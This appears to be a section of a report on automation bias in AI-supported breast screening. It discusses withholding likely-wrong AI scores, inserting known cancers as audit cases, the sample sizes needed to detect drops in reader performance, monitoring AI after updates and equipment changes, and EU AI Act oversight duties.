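An advantage of alerts is that readers search the mammogram without knowing the AI's assessment. Readers could still come to depend on the alerts and search less carefully, and the German study can't rule this out.

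### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

The opposite approach is to show the AI's output by default and withhold it where it is likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the AI scored each condition separately. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with AI. For one randomly chosen group, the AI replaced its wrong scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

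The table covers only the conditions for which the AI was wrong and a few correct scores that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld score gave no indication either way, yet many apparently took it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers also knew which scores were wrong. A real system would have to estimate this, so it would probably do worse.

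The task differed from mammography, which limits the lesson for screening, but the error that remained is the one that matters most in screening. A blank image could mean that the AI found nothing or that it withheld its result, and a reader could easily treat both as reassurance. In an exploratory comparison, undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

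### Inserted test cases

Airport security services put images of fake weapons into real baggage scans, and a breast screening service could similarly add mammograms with known cancers to ordinary worklists. This might keep readers alert by making cancer less rare in the worklist, or measure how many cancers they miss, but the two uses need very different numbers of cases.

The evidence on alertness is discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether inserted cases could replace the second reader. In the double-reading condition, two people searched each image for a target present in 4% of images, and a third settled disagreements. In the other condition, one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback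 on them.

The first experiment used letters hidden in visual noise, and the second used blurred discs that looked somewhat like tumours. In both, participants found more targets and became more willing to say a target was present. The odds that their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) had improved were about 3 to 1 in the first experiment and slightly below even in the second, where false alarms almost tripled. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial.

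The participants were mostly students, and each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so a moderate gain or loss in d′ could have gone unnoticed. The comparison was also demanding, because the inserted cases had to make up for the loss of a whole reader. It does not show whether inserting cases would help a service that kept both readers.

Chen and Howe also describe earlier experiments with short bursts of common targets. In one, 1,000 baggage scans with few targets were interrupted by ten blocks of 40 scans, in which half the scans contained a target and people received feedback. The rarity of targets no longer made people miss more of them, but false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of people who check cervical smears, did find a higher d′. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. At 400 burst examinations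 per 1,000, someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year would have 2,000 more to read, which would take about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. A service that only wants readers to recall more readily can ask them to do so, without the extra reading time.

Auditing takes far fewer cases and provides information that routine figures can't. A service could collect cancers that its AI missed but that readers can see, then insert them into routine reading with the AI's result visible half the time and hidden the other half. If AI lowered detection from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham, about 34 readings in each condition would probably be enough to detect the drop. Ten readers would need about seven inserted cases each. To detect a fall from 75% to 65%, they would need about 65 each, still only a little over 1% of a year's reading. Both figures are minimums, because different readers' judgments of the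 same cancer aren't fully independent.

The service has to remove each test case before it leads to a letter or an appointment, as the Boston researchers did when they added test mammograms to clinical work. Readers should agree to the audit in advance. The service should use the results for feedback rather than discipline, since readers who fear a bad score may recall everyone whose mammogram looks slightly doubtful.

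### What routine figures can detect

At a prevalence of 0.7%, a reader of 5,000 examinations a year sees about 35 cancers. If the reader's sensitivity falls from 75% to 65%, they find about 23 cancers instead of 26. That number varies by about five in either direction by chance alone, so nobody could notice the drop. A fall in the same reader's recall rate from 3% to 2% would be easier to detect, because recalls would drop from 150 to 100 and that number varies by only about 12 by chance.

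If both changes happened together, the reader would avoid about 13 false recalls for each extra cancer missed. The lowest ratio implied by Dutch practice was 18, so this would be a bad trade. But the service would see only the drop in recalls, which would look like an improvement.

How much data a service has to pool follows from the size of the change it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two equal periods, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about this many cases in each period:

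n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for those two requirements. For sensitivity, n is the number of cancers, so dividing it by the prevalence gives the number of examinations. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 65% requires 325 cancers in each period, or about 46,500 examinations.

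| Change | Examinations in each period | One reader | Ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, 3% to 2% | 3,800 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Sensitivity, 75% to 65% | 46,500 | 9 years | 11 months |
| Detection rate, 5.25 to 4.55 per 1,000 | 156,000 | 31 years | 3 years |
| Sensitivity in a low-risk list, 65% to 35% | 33,000 | 7 years | 8 months |
| Sensitivity in a low-risk list, 75% to 65% | 271,000 | 54 years | 5 years |

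Each reader in the table reads 5,000 examinations a year from the list in question, and no two readers read the same examination. The sensitivity rows exclude the wait for interval cancers, so ten readers would need about three years, including two years of follow-up, to detect the ten-point fall in sensitivity. The third row shows the same fall measured by the detection rate, which needs no follow-up but takes just as long because the number of women with cancer also varies.

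If the prevalence of cancer on a low-risk list is 0.12%, each reader will have six cancers a year among the women on that list. With so few, a single service could at best notice a very large fall in sensitivity, and detecting a smaller one would require national data. But a reader who recalls 1.5% of the women on the list recalls 75 a year, so the service would notice if that number halved.

The Google researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the detection rate in their London trial (0.79%), it would require 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. They found that rates varied widely from week to week, which makes early drift hard to detect.

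Professional advice doesn't fully reflect these limits. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* says that nobody knows the best way to introduce AI and therefore recommends monitoring recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. These rates are useful, but they can stay steady while readers miss more of the cancers that the AI misses and find more of those it marks.

It is also useful to track how often readers disagree with the AI, because this requires no data on cancer outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks this for an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, disagreement fell at first and then partly recovered. The researchers mention automation bias as one possible reason for changes over time. A falling rate could also mean that readers have learned where the AI is right, so it does not prove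 there is a problem, but it is a reason to investigate further, perhaps with inserted cases.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests using the radiologist's report as a stand-in for the truth when monitoring an AI continuously. This is circular if radiologists see the AI's output, because the more they defer to it, the more accurate it appears. A service could avoid the problem by hiding the AI in a random 5% of examinations. With 50,000 examinations a year, that would be enough to detect a drop in the recall rate from 3% without AI to 2% with it, and changes over time couldn't explain the difference.

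Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A service that tests 20 readers every month at the 5% level will wrongly suspect one of them about 12 times a year. Investigating only changes of more than three standard deviations reduces that to less than once a year.

### Updates, new machines and training

An AI's performance can change suddenly when its manufacturer updates it. Brady and colleagues cite a breast-screening product whose recall rate changed so much after an update that users had to reset the threshold. They recommend repeating the local test after any relevant change to the software or imaging equipment, and at least once a year. Hall reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser also recommends regular tests on a separate local dataset.

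A fixed set of stored examinations is ideal for testing software updates, because the old and new versions score the same images and any changed result comes from the update. The set can't show the effect of a new mammography machine, because its images come from older machines. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. Tracking the AI's flag rate separately for each machine would reveal a jump of that size within about 500 examinations.

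Brady and colleagues also want services to decide in advance whom to notify if the AI fails and how to work in the meantime. A failure would create a serious staffing problem for services that use AI for triage. A service that had cut its readings by 44%, as in MASAI, would need 79% more readings to return to double reading. It should know who would do those extra readings before it cuts any reader posts.

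The joint statement recommends continuing education about relying on AI too much or too little, including the kinds of cases in which the local system fails. It also notes that staff turnover brings in new users who need the same training. Conti and colleagues suggest cognitive exercises, simulations and sessions in which senior trainees present selected interpretation errors to junior ones. These ideas are sensible, but there is little direct evidence for them in breast imaging. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no clear effect from videos about AI's weaknesses. Showing readers which inserted cancers they missed when the AI marked nothing might work better, because it concerns their own decisions, but it also needs testing.

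### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't require anyone to measure automation bias, and it sets no limit on it.

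*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this awareness duty hard to enforce and argues that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The mammography experiments support that criticism. Much of the risk depends on when readers see the AI's output and who else reads the examination, and a screening service has partial control over both.

The duty doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products and gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August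 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. This deadline may cover many publicly run screening programmes.

The date or the duty could change again. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for such products. For now, the European Union requires providers and users of AI only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, which is weaker than the earlier requirement to ensure it.
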